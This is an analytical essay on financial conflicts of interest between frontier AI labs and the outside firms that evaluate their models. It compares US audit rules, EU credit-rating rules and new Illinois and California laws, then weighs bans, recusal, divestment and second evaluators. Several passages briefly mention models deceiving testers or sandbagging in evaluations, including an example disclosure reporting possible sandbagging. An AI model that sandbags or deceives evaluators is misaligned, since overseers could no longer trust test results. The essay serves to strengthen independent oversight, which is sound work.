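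Expert readers may not be much better than students at adjusting for conflicts of interest. In research described by Carnegie Mellon University, most scientists who reviewed papers for a journal strongly believed they could correct for an author's conflict, but even experienced reviewers usually couldn't name a specific way to do it. Nobody had told them whether to reject the paper, examine its methods more closely, or do something else.

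Readers of a model evaluation face the same problem. They might learn that a lab owns part of the evaluator, but they can't correct for that by subtracting a fixed amount from a paragraph about whether a model tried to deceive its testers. A disclosure would be more useful if it also gave readers something to check, such as which conclusions the investor would have preferred, who made the final decision about them, and whether anyone without a tie to the lab had seen the evidence.

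Disclosure also helps people who can seek a second opinion, which the students in the coin experiment could not do. A journalist who knew that OpenAI had funded Red Queen Bio could have asked an unconnected biologist to comment on the 79-fold gain. A regulator could ask for a second test, and a lab that expected such a request might choose a different evaluator from the start.

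## When a stake disqualifies an evaluator

Disclosure leaves readers to decide how far to trust an evaluator that has a conflict of interest. Independence rules can go further and disqualify an evaluator because of its ties to the lab, whether or not those ties have affected its work.

To apply such a rule to Plumbline, a regulator would only have to find out who owned it. The regulator wouldn't have to show that Plumbline had softened a report, which would be nearly impossible with so few models to compare. But the rule also disqualifies evaluators that would have done the job honestly.

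Lawmakers can ban stakes outright, cap them at a percentage or require disclosure, and they often combine these rules. Suppose a lab owns 2% of an evaluator and wants to hire it. An outright ban would forbid this, while a 10% cap would allow it. A disclosure rule would allow it even if the lab owned 30%, as long as the evaluator told its readers about the stake.

The new state laws on AI auditors in Illinois and California won't apply until 2028 or 2029. Accounting and credit ratings have had independence rules for much longer.

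### Accounting firms

American public companies must hire an outside accounting firm to audit their accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 2-01 (2021) defines when such a firm is independent. The general standard is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would think the auditor capable of objective and impartial judgment. The rule also lists ties that always disqualify an auditor.

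One of these is an investment by the client in its own auditor. An auditor isn't independent if the client has, or has agreed to acquire, "any direct investment in the accounting firm". The ban has no minimum and covers notes and options as well as shares, so a lab couldn't avoid it by lending Plumbline money that later converted into stock. If the same rule applied to evaluators, Anthropic's 0.4% stake would disqualify Goodfire from evaluating Anthropic, just as Meta's 49% stake would disqualify Scale AI from evaluating Meta.

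The rule is more lenient towards a client's officers and directors, whose stakes disqualify the auditor only if they own more than 5% of the auditor. Suppose Ben Mann of Anthropic put $500,000 into AIUC's $15 million seed round, and the round bought a fifth of the company. He would own about 0.7% of AIUC, so his stake wouldn't automatically stop AIUC from evaluating Anthropic.

Sam Altman's arrangement with the OpenAI Startup Fund might well have broken the rule. The 5% limit covers beneficial owners, which in securities law generally include people who control how shares are voted. If the fund had bought 6% of an evaluator while Altman controlled it, the evaluator probably couldn't have judged OpenAI, even though Altman had no financial interest in the fund.

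Shares that the auditor owns in its client also disqualify it, again with no minimum. The rule covers shares held by the firm, the staff involved in the audit and their immediate families. If one of Plumbline's researchers still had shares in the lab where she used to work, and she joined the team testing that lab, her shares would disqualify the whole company.

The Securities and Exchange Commission's list of disqualifying financial ties does not include a fund that simply owns part of both the auditor and the client. The Commission would probably have to apply its general standard, under which it considers, among other things, whether a relationship creates "a mutual or conflicting interest". Menlo's stakes in Goodfire and Anthropic arguably create such an interest.

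Accounting firms have traditionally belonged to their partners, so a ban on investment by clients has little effect on them. A startup that tests AI models usually needs outside investors, and a lab may be one of the few that understand its work.

### Credit rating agencies

Rating agencies have outside shareholders, and European rules on those shareholders use percentages. *Regulation (EU) No 462/2013* amended those rules, and ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, publishes the current text of the annex on conflicts of interest.

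An agency may not issue a new rating of a company that owns 10% or more of the agency's capital or voting rights, so a company can't avoid the ban by buying only non-voting shares. If the agency has already rated the company, it must immediately disclose that the stake may have affected the rating, and consider whether to rate the company again or withdraw the rating.

The annex also covers shared investors:

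| The shareholder's stake in the agency | Its stake in the rated company | What the agency must do |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10%, or significant influence in some other way | At least 10%, or a seat on the board | Issue no new rating; disclose the tie if a rating already exists |
| At least 5%, or significant influence in some other way | At least 5%, or a seat on the board | Disclose the tie if a rating already exists |

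A shareholder with a small stake in the agency can therefore still count if it has significant influence there, perhaps through a board seat. The agency has to disclose under these provisions only if the shareholder also owns at least 5% of the rated company or sits on that company's board.

This would work badly for AI. Menlo reportedly owned about 1.66% of Anthropic before the listing, far below both thresholds, yet one estimate puts its stake at $25 billion. Google, which is expected to own more than 10% of Anthropic, would meet both thresholds if it also bought 10% of Plumbline.

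A better measure would be how much of the investor's own money is in the lab. The study of Moody's used a similar measure to decide which companies counted as related to its shareholders. The American audit rule also has a similar test, for a different purpose. If an auditor invests in an undiversified fund that has 20% or more of its money in the client, the auditor counts as having invested in the client directly.

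A rule for AI evaluators could treat any large investor in Plumbline as if it were the lab if the lab's shares made up 20% or more of that investor's holdings. Regulators would have to count all of a venture firm's funds together. Otherwise Menlo could point out that the fund that bought Goodfire's shares is separate from the special-purpose vehicles that hold some of its Anthropic shares.

The European rules are much stricter about securities that the agency itself owns. An agency can't rate a company if it, or anyone directly involved in its ratings, owns any of the company's shares or bonds, except through diversified funds. This makes sense, because an evaluator's stake in the company it evaluates is the more direct conflict.

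An agency must also publish the names of rated companies that provide more than 5% of its yearly revenue. Under the same rule, an evaluator with four customers would probably have to name all of them. For many evaluators, readers would learn more from those names than from a list of shareholders, since a large contract is usually a more serious conflict than a small stake.

### Illinois

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement begins in January 2028 and applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates.

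The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* flatly bars a lab from hiring an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party". Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* also describes the ban as applying in both directions. The lab can pay the auditor a fee, but the fee can't depend on the result.

The act's definitions don't include "financial interest". Shares are the obvious example, and no minimum applies, so Anthropic apparently couldn't hire Goodfire as its auditor unless it sold its 0.4% stake in the company. It is less clear whether a loan, a large unpaid bill or a promise to invest later would count.

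Sharing an investor with a lab apparently wouldn't disqualify an auditor, because neither company would own any part of the other. An investment from the Anthology Fund apparently wouldn't either, if Anthropic has no money in the fund. An investment from OpenAI's second startup fund might, if OpenAI is in fact the fund's only investor, because OpenAI would then gain whenever the startup's shares rose.

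The ban on financial interests applies only to the yearly auditor, who checks whether the lab has written a safety framework, followed it and published what the law requires. The auditor doesn't have to test a model. Outside evaluators may do that separately, and the framework must describe how the lab uses them, but the ban doesn't cover them.

OpenAI could therefore still ask Red Queen Bio, in which it owns shares, whether a new model could help someone make a virus. An independent auditor would later check whether OpenAI had followed its framework. When OpenAI released the model, it would have to summarise how much outside evaluators were involved, but this provision doesn't require it to say that it owned part of one.

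Illinois relies on disclosure to address individual auditors' conflicts of interest. The audit report must list the people who worked on it, describe any conflicts they have, and explain how the auditor manages conflicts. The lab must publish the report, with appropriate redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

### California

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and neither contains a percentage or an explicit rule about shares.

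California's *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) will make auditors register with the state from January 2029 if they check whether an AI system has the internal controls that state law requires. An auditor can't take a job if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that "would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence or objectivity". An ordinary fee alone doesn't disqualify an auditor.

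An earlier draft of the law, from 2025, would have barred an auditor with any financial interest in the company it audited, apart from its fee, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. That ban was stricter than the final law but narrower. It covered only what the auditor owned, so a lab that owned 49% of its auditor might have complied. The final wording lets the state consider stakes in both directions, and probably shared investors too, but an auditor can't be sure in advance which of these will disqualify it.

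AB 1405 also bars auditors from judging their own work. If Goodfire had helped design the system OpenAI uses to monitor its training runs, for example, it couldn't audit that system, even though OpenAI owns no shares in Goodfire. For a company that sells both safety tools and tests, this rule could be a bigger obstacle than who its investors are.

The second law sets up a voluntary scheme in which the state designates "independent verification organizations". The text published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to write the criteria. The agency must consider whether an organisation manages its conflicts of interest, is free from the control of the company it assesses, and has no "operational or management dependence" on that company. Designated organisations must also report funding changes relevant to their independence.

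Labs don't have to hire one of these organisations, but if somebody sues a lab over harm from its model, a court can take into account an audit that meets the standards. A lab would therefore have a legal reason to want a favourable audit, so the criteria for independence still matter.

The agencies that run the two schemes could still add an ownership rule. AB 1405 lets its agency adopt further independence standards, and SB 813 leaves most of the detail to the criteria. The agencies could copy the flat ban from Illinois or a threshold from the European rules on credit ratings.

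### The White House accord and evaluators' own policies

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of oversight in the voluntary accord of September 2026: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's wording, but none of the quoted passages defines "independent" or mentions shares.

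The signatories didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. They did promise to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to agree on a definition of independence without waiting for a law. Each would have to accept limits on its own investments but would gain some assurance about its rivals' evaluators.

Evaluators can also set stricter rules for themselves than these laws do. METR refuses payment for its risk assessments, though all of the laws allow ordinary fees. METR would pass any test based on shares or fees, but it still needs access that only the labs can provide. California's phrase "operational dependence" comes closest to covering this dependence on access, but an agency that read it strictly might find that no evaluator of unreleased models qualifies.

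### The rules applied to four stakes

The table shows how each rule would treat four kinds of stake if it applied to AI evaluators. The companies in brackets are examples, and none is known to be planning an audit of this kind. The 15% is a guess at Menlo's share of Goodfire.

| Stake | US rule for accountants | EU rule for rating agencies | Illinois act | California's AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
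| The lab owns 0.4% of the evaluator (Anthropic and Goodfire) | Disqualified | Eligible | Disqualified | Probably eligible |
| The lab led the evaluator's seed round (OpenAI and Red Queen Bio) | Disqualified | Disqualified if the stake is 10% or more | Disqualified | Probably disqualified |
| The lab owns 49% without votes (Meta and Scale) | Disqualified | Disqualified | Disqualified | Almost certainly disqualified |
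| An investor owns 15% of the evaluator and under 2% of the lab (Menlo, Goodfire and Anthropic) | Eligible unless it fails the general standard | Eligible | Apparently eligible | Unclear |

The four rules give the same result only for the 49% stake. They differ most on the smallest stake, which the two flat bans treat the same as the largest. Under the European rules, a stake of 0.4% wouldn't prevent an agency from issuing a rating, but the agency would still have to manage and disclose any conflict that might influence its analysts.

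Whether OpenAI's stake in Red Queen Bio exceeds the European threshold could depend on how much of the $15 million seed round OpenAI supplied, which outsiders don't know. If the round's investors bought a fifth of the company, supplying $8 million would give OpenAI about 10.7%, which is over the threshold, while supplying $7 million would give it 9.3%, which is under.

Dilution can also bring a lab's stake below the threshold without making it less valuable. If Red Queen Bio later sold a fifth of itself to new investors, OpenAI's 10.7% would shrink to about 8.5%, and Red Queen Bio would become eligible to judge OpenAI, even though OpenAI's shares might be worth several times what they were before. The threshold should probably apply to the largest percentage the lab has held in, say, the past three years.

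The rules are weakest on shared investors, although Menlo's stakes in both Anthropic and Goodfire create a more serious conflict than Anthropic's own stake in Goodfire. Under three of the four rules, Menlo's stakes would not clearly disqualify Goodfire from evaluating Anthropic. If Anthropic sold its Goodfire shares to Menlo, Goodfire would become eligible in Illinois, even though the conflict created by Menlo's stakes would be slightly greater.

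None of the rules specifically covers a stake held by a rival of the lab being audited, so Anthropic's shares in Goodfire wouldn't automatically disqualify Goodfire from auditing OpenAI. California's wording and the American general standard might still cover this case, since a tie to a rival can also make an auditor less objective.

### Would a flat ban leave enough evaluators?

A flat ban is easy to apply. Nobody has to work out whether $1 million is enough to influence a startup, and a lab can't avoid the ban by owning 9.9% instead of 10%. It also covers small stakes that carry special rights, which a percentage threshold would miss.

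The main argument against a ban is that few organisations can test frontier models well, and a ban would leave fewer. How many it would exclude depends on what it covers. Of the six evaluators compared in the previous section, only Red Queen Bio is known to have tested a model for a lab that owns part of it. A ban like the one in Illinois would exclude Red Queen Bio from judging OpenAI and leave the other five eligible.

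A ban on evaluators part-owned by any frontier lab would also exclude Goodfire, leaving METR, Faculty and two government bodies. Labs can't simply hire a government body, so in practice they would be choosing between METR and Faculty. Extending the ban to evaluators backed by any investor with shares in a lab would make it very hard for new evaluators to raise money.

A ban can do harm if the remaining evaluators are less skilled. In the earlier example, a tester with a conflict of interest reported 14 of the 20 serious problems in a set of models. Suppose a ban forces the labs to use an independent but inexperienced tester that finds only 12. The new tester would be more honest but would warn readers about fewer problems. The ban would help only if the replacement found more than 14, or if the old tester was likely to become more biased over time.

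This is a good argument against a sudden ban but a weaker one against a ban with notice. Illinois passed its law about eighteen months before the first audits are due, which gives labs time to sell small stakes. The evaluators would lose very little money. For example, other investors could easily have supplied Anthropic's part of Goodfire's Series A.

A startup whose seed round is led by a lab would find it harder to comply with a ban on auditing its investors. Red Queen Bio might have struggled to raise $15 million without OpenAI. Under a ban, its founders would have had to choose between taking OpenAI's money and keeping the right to audit OpenAI, and a company that sells defences against biological threats might reasonably take the money. The public would then have lost a possible auditor, though one with limited independence.

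Labs could also abuse a flat ban if somebody else chose their auditors. A lab that feared a strict evaluator could disqualify it by buying a few of its shares from a former employee. Labs don't need to do this now because they can hire a different evaluator. If regulators begin to assign auditors, they should ignore shares that a lab buys without the evaluator's consent, or evaluators should forbid their shareholders to sell to labs.

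On balance, a flat ban on the lab's own stake seems right for an audit that the law requires. It removes an obvious conflict with very few drawbacks, and the lab can comply by selling. The ban would be too blunt for private tests and joint research, where the evaluator's skill may matter more and the lab is the main reader. It should also come with a rule on shared investors, because without one it would mostly address the milder conflict.

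A regulator could also allow exceptions, for example if Plumbline had the only reliable test for sandbagging. The lab could apply for permission to use Plumbline once, explain publicly why nobody else could do the work, and pay for an independent check. The permission should expire, so that the lab has a reason to help other evaluators learn the technique.

### Recusal

Recusal means a person with a conflict takes no part in a particular decision. It suits a conflict that belongs to one director or researcher rather than to the whole company. Plumbline can recuse a director, but if the lab owns part of Plumbline, the only complete recusal is to turn down the job.

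The European rules on credit ratings show what recusal should cover. Anyone who owns a rated company's shares, or recently had a job or business relationship with it that might cause a conflict, may not participate in the rating or "otherwise influence" it. So a director with a conflict should leave the room before a vote, and he also shouldn't read the draft, call the researchers or privately tell the chief executive what he thinks.

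Plumbline also needs someone else to make the decision. Its board has two founders and a partner from the lead investor. If the partner is recused, the founders would decide alone, and they may be just as worried about losing the lab's business. European rating agencies must have at least two independent board members, making up at least a third of the board. Their pay can't depend on how well the business does, and they serve one fixed term of up to five years. Plumbline could add two such members to its board and let them decide any dispute about a report on a lab with a tie to the company.

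Recusal can also cover people who change jobs. California's AB 1405 keeps auditors off an audit for 12 months if they played an important role in the work under review while at the company. In Europe, an analyst must wait six months after a rating before taking a key management position at the rated company. If an analyst leaves to join a company he helped rate, the agency must review two years of his relevant work.

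A review of past work seems particularly useful for AI evaluators because it doesn't keep anyone from taking a job. If Plumbline's head of testing left for a lab, a colleague could recheck her recent reports on that lab. Plumbline would need to keep the transcripts and records of who made each decision, as European agencies must for at least five years.

### Selling the stake

If the lab sells its shares, it loses its vote and no longer gains when the evaluator does well, though the details of the sale matter.

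A lab that owns a stake in its evaluator should sell it before the test begins. Under the American audit rule, an auditor that owns shares in a new client can still take the job if it sells them before signing the contract or starting work, whichever comes first. Someone who unexpectedly inherits shares has 30 days to sell them after learning about them and gaining the right to sell. These exceptions cover only the auditor's holdings, not a client's stake in its auditor.

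Private shares can be hard to sell, but a small stake shouldn't be. Goodfire, for example, could buy back Anthropic's shares with about 3% of the money it raised in its Series B. Or Anthropic could sell them to a new investor, preferably one that owns no part of Anthropic.

The sale must also be complete. A lab that keeps an option to buy the shares back, or that gets a higher price if the evaluator does well next year, still has a financial interest. Putting the shares in a trust that somebody else manages doesn't remove that interest, because their value still belongs to the lab. Any side letter that gives the lab information or a first right to buy the company should end on the day of the sale.

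Selling is much less practical for a shared investor. Menlo would be very unlikely to sell $25 billion of Anthropic shares so that Goodfire could audit Anthropic. It might sell its Goodfire shares, but Goodfire would then lose its best-informed investor. More realistically, Menlo could give up its board seat and votes in Goodfire. It would still want Anthropic to do well, but it would have fewer ways to influence Goodfire in Anthropic's favor.

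A sale doesn't remove the lab's power as a customer or as a supplier of models, which Plumbline can limit only through its contracts.

### A second evaluator

A second evaluator can check the work of one with a conflict of interest. The lab can then use Plumbline's expertise without asking readers to rely on Plumbline alone.

In the earlier example, the tester with a conflict misses six of 20 serious problems, and the inexperienced independent tester misses eight. If they work separately and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same 2.4 problems on average (20 × 6/20 × 8/20). Some problems are hard for everyone to find, so the overlap would probably be larger. But as long as both publish what they find, together they can't miss more than the six that the tester with a conflict missed.

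The second evaluator could sometimes regrade a random sample of the first evaluator's results instead of repeating the whole test. Suppose Plumbline recorded 2,000 conversations with a model and wrongly marked 5% of them as harmless. A sample of 200 would contain about ten of these mistakes, enough to show that something was wrong. Regrading would cost far less than a new test, but it wouldn't reveal scenarios that Plumbline had chosen not to try.

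To be useful, the second evaluator must have no tie to the lab or to Plumbline, and Plumbline shouldn't choose it. It also needs the original records rather than a summary. The two evaluators should write their conclusions before comparing them. If they disagree, the public report should explain how.

The cost of checking every test may be hard to justify. A sensible compromise would be to check the conclusions that matter most, such as a finding that a model falls just short of a safety threshold.

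### What a useful disclosure would contain

Readers can do almost nothing with the statement "Lab A is an investor in Plumbline," though it is accurate. A good disclosure should help them find the parts of a report to check more closely.

An evaluator's disclosure should give the size of the lab's stake, any special rights attached to it, and the lab's share of the evaluator's revenue. It should name large shareholders that also have a lot of money in the lab and explain who controls access to the models. Then it should connect these facts to the close decisions in the evaluation report, including any changes the lab requested.

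Plumbline could put something like this on the first page:

> Plumbline tested this model for Lab A in March. Lab A owns 2% of Plumbline, worth about $4 million, but has no board seat and no right to see our accounts. Fund B owns 15% of Plumbline and appoints one of our five directors. Shares in Lab A make up about a third of Fund B's investments. Lab A paid us 30% of last year's revenue and can end our access to its models on 90 days' notice. Lab A would benefit if we found no sandbagging. We found possible sandbagging in 3 of 1,000 trials and judged it minor. Our head of testing, who owns no shares in Lab A, made that judgment. Fund B's director did not see the report before publication. Lab A asked for four changes. We corrected two facts, removed one trade secret and refused to soften one conclusion. Evaluator C, which has no financial tie to Lab A or to us, regraded 200 trials and disagreed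 with our grades on six.

A reader who saw this could go straight to the three possible cases of sandbagging and the six disagreements. A journalist could ask Evaluator C about them. A regulator could also use the percentages to apply its own threshold.

Some of this would be awkward to publish. A lab might not want its rivals to know how much it pays Plumbline, and Fund B might refuse to reveal what share of its investments is in one company. Plumbline could give ranges instead, such as "between 25% and 50%". If an investor won't provide even a range, Plumbline should tell readers which investor refused.

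Plumbline should also date the statement and update it when the facts change, for example if one of its backers takes a job at a lab.
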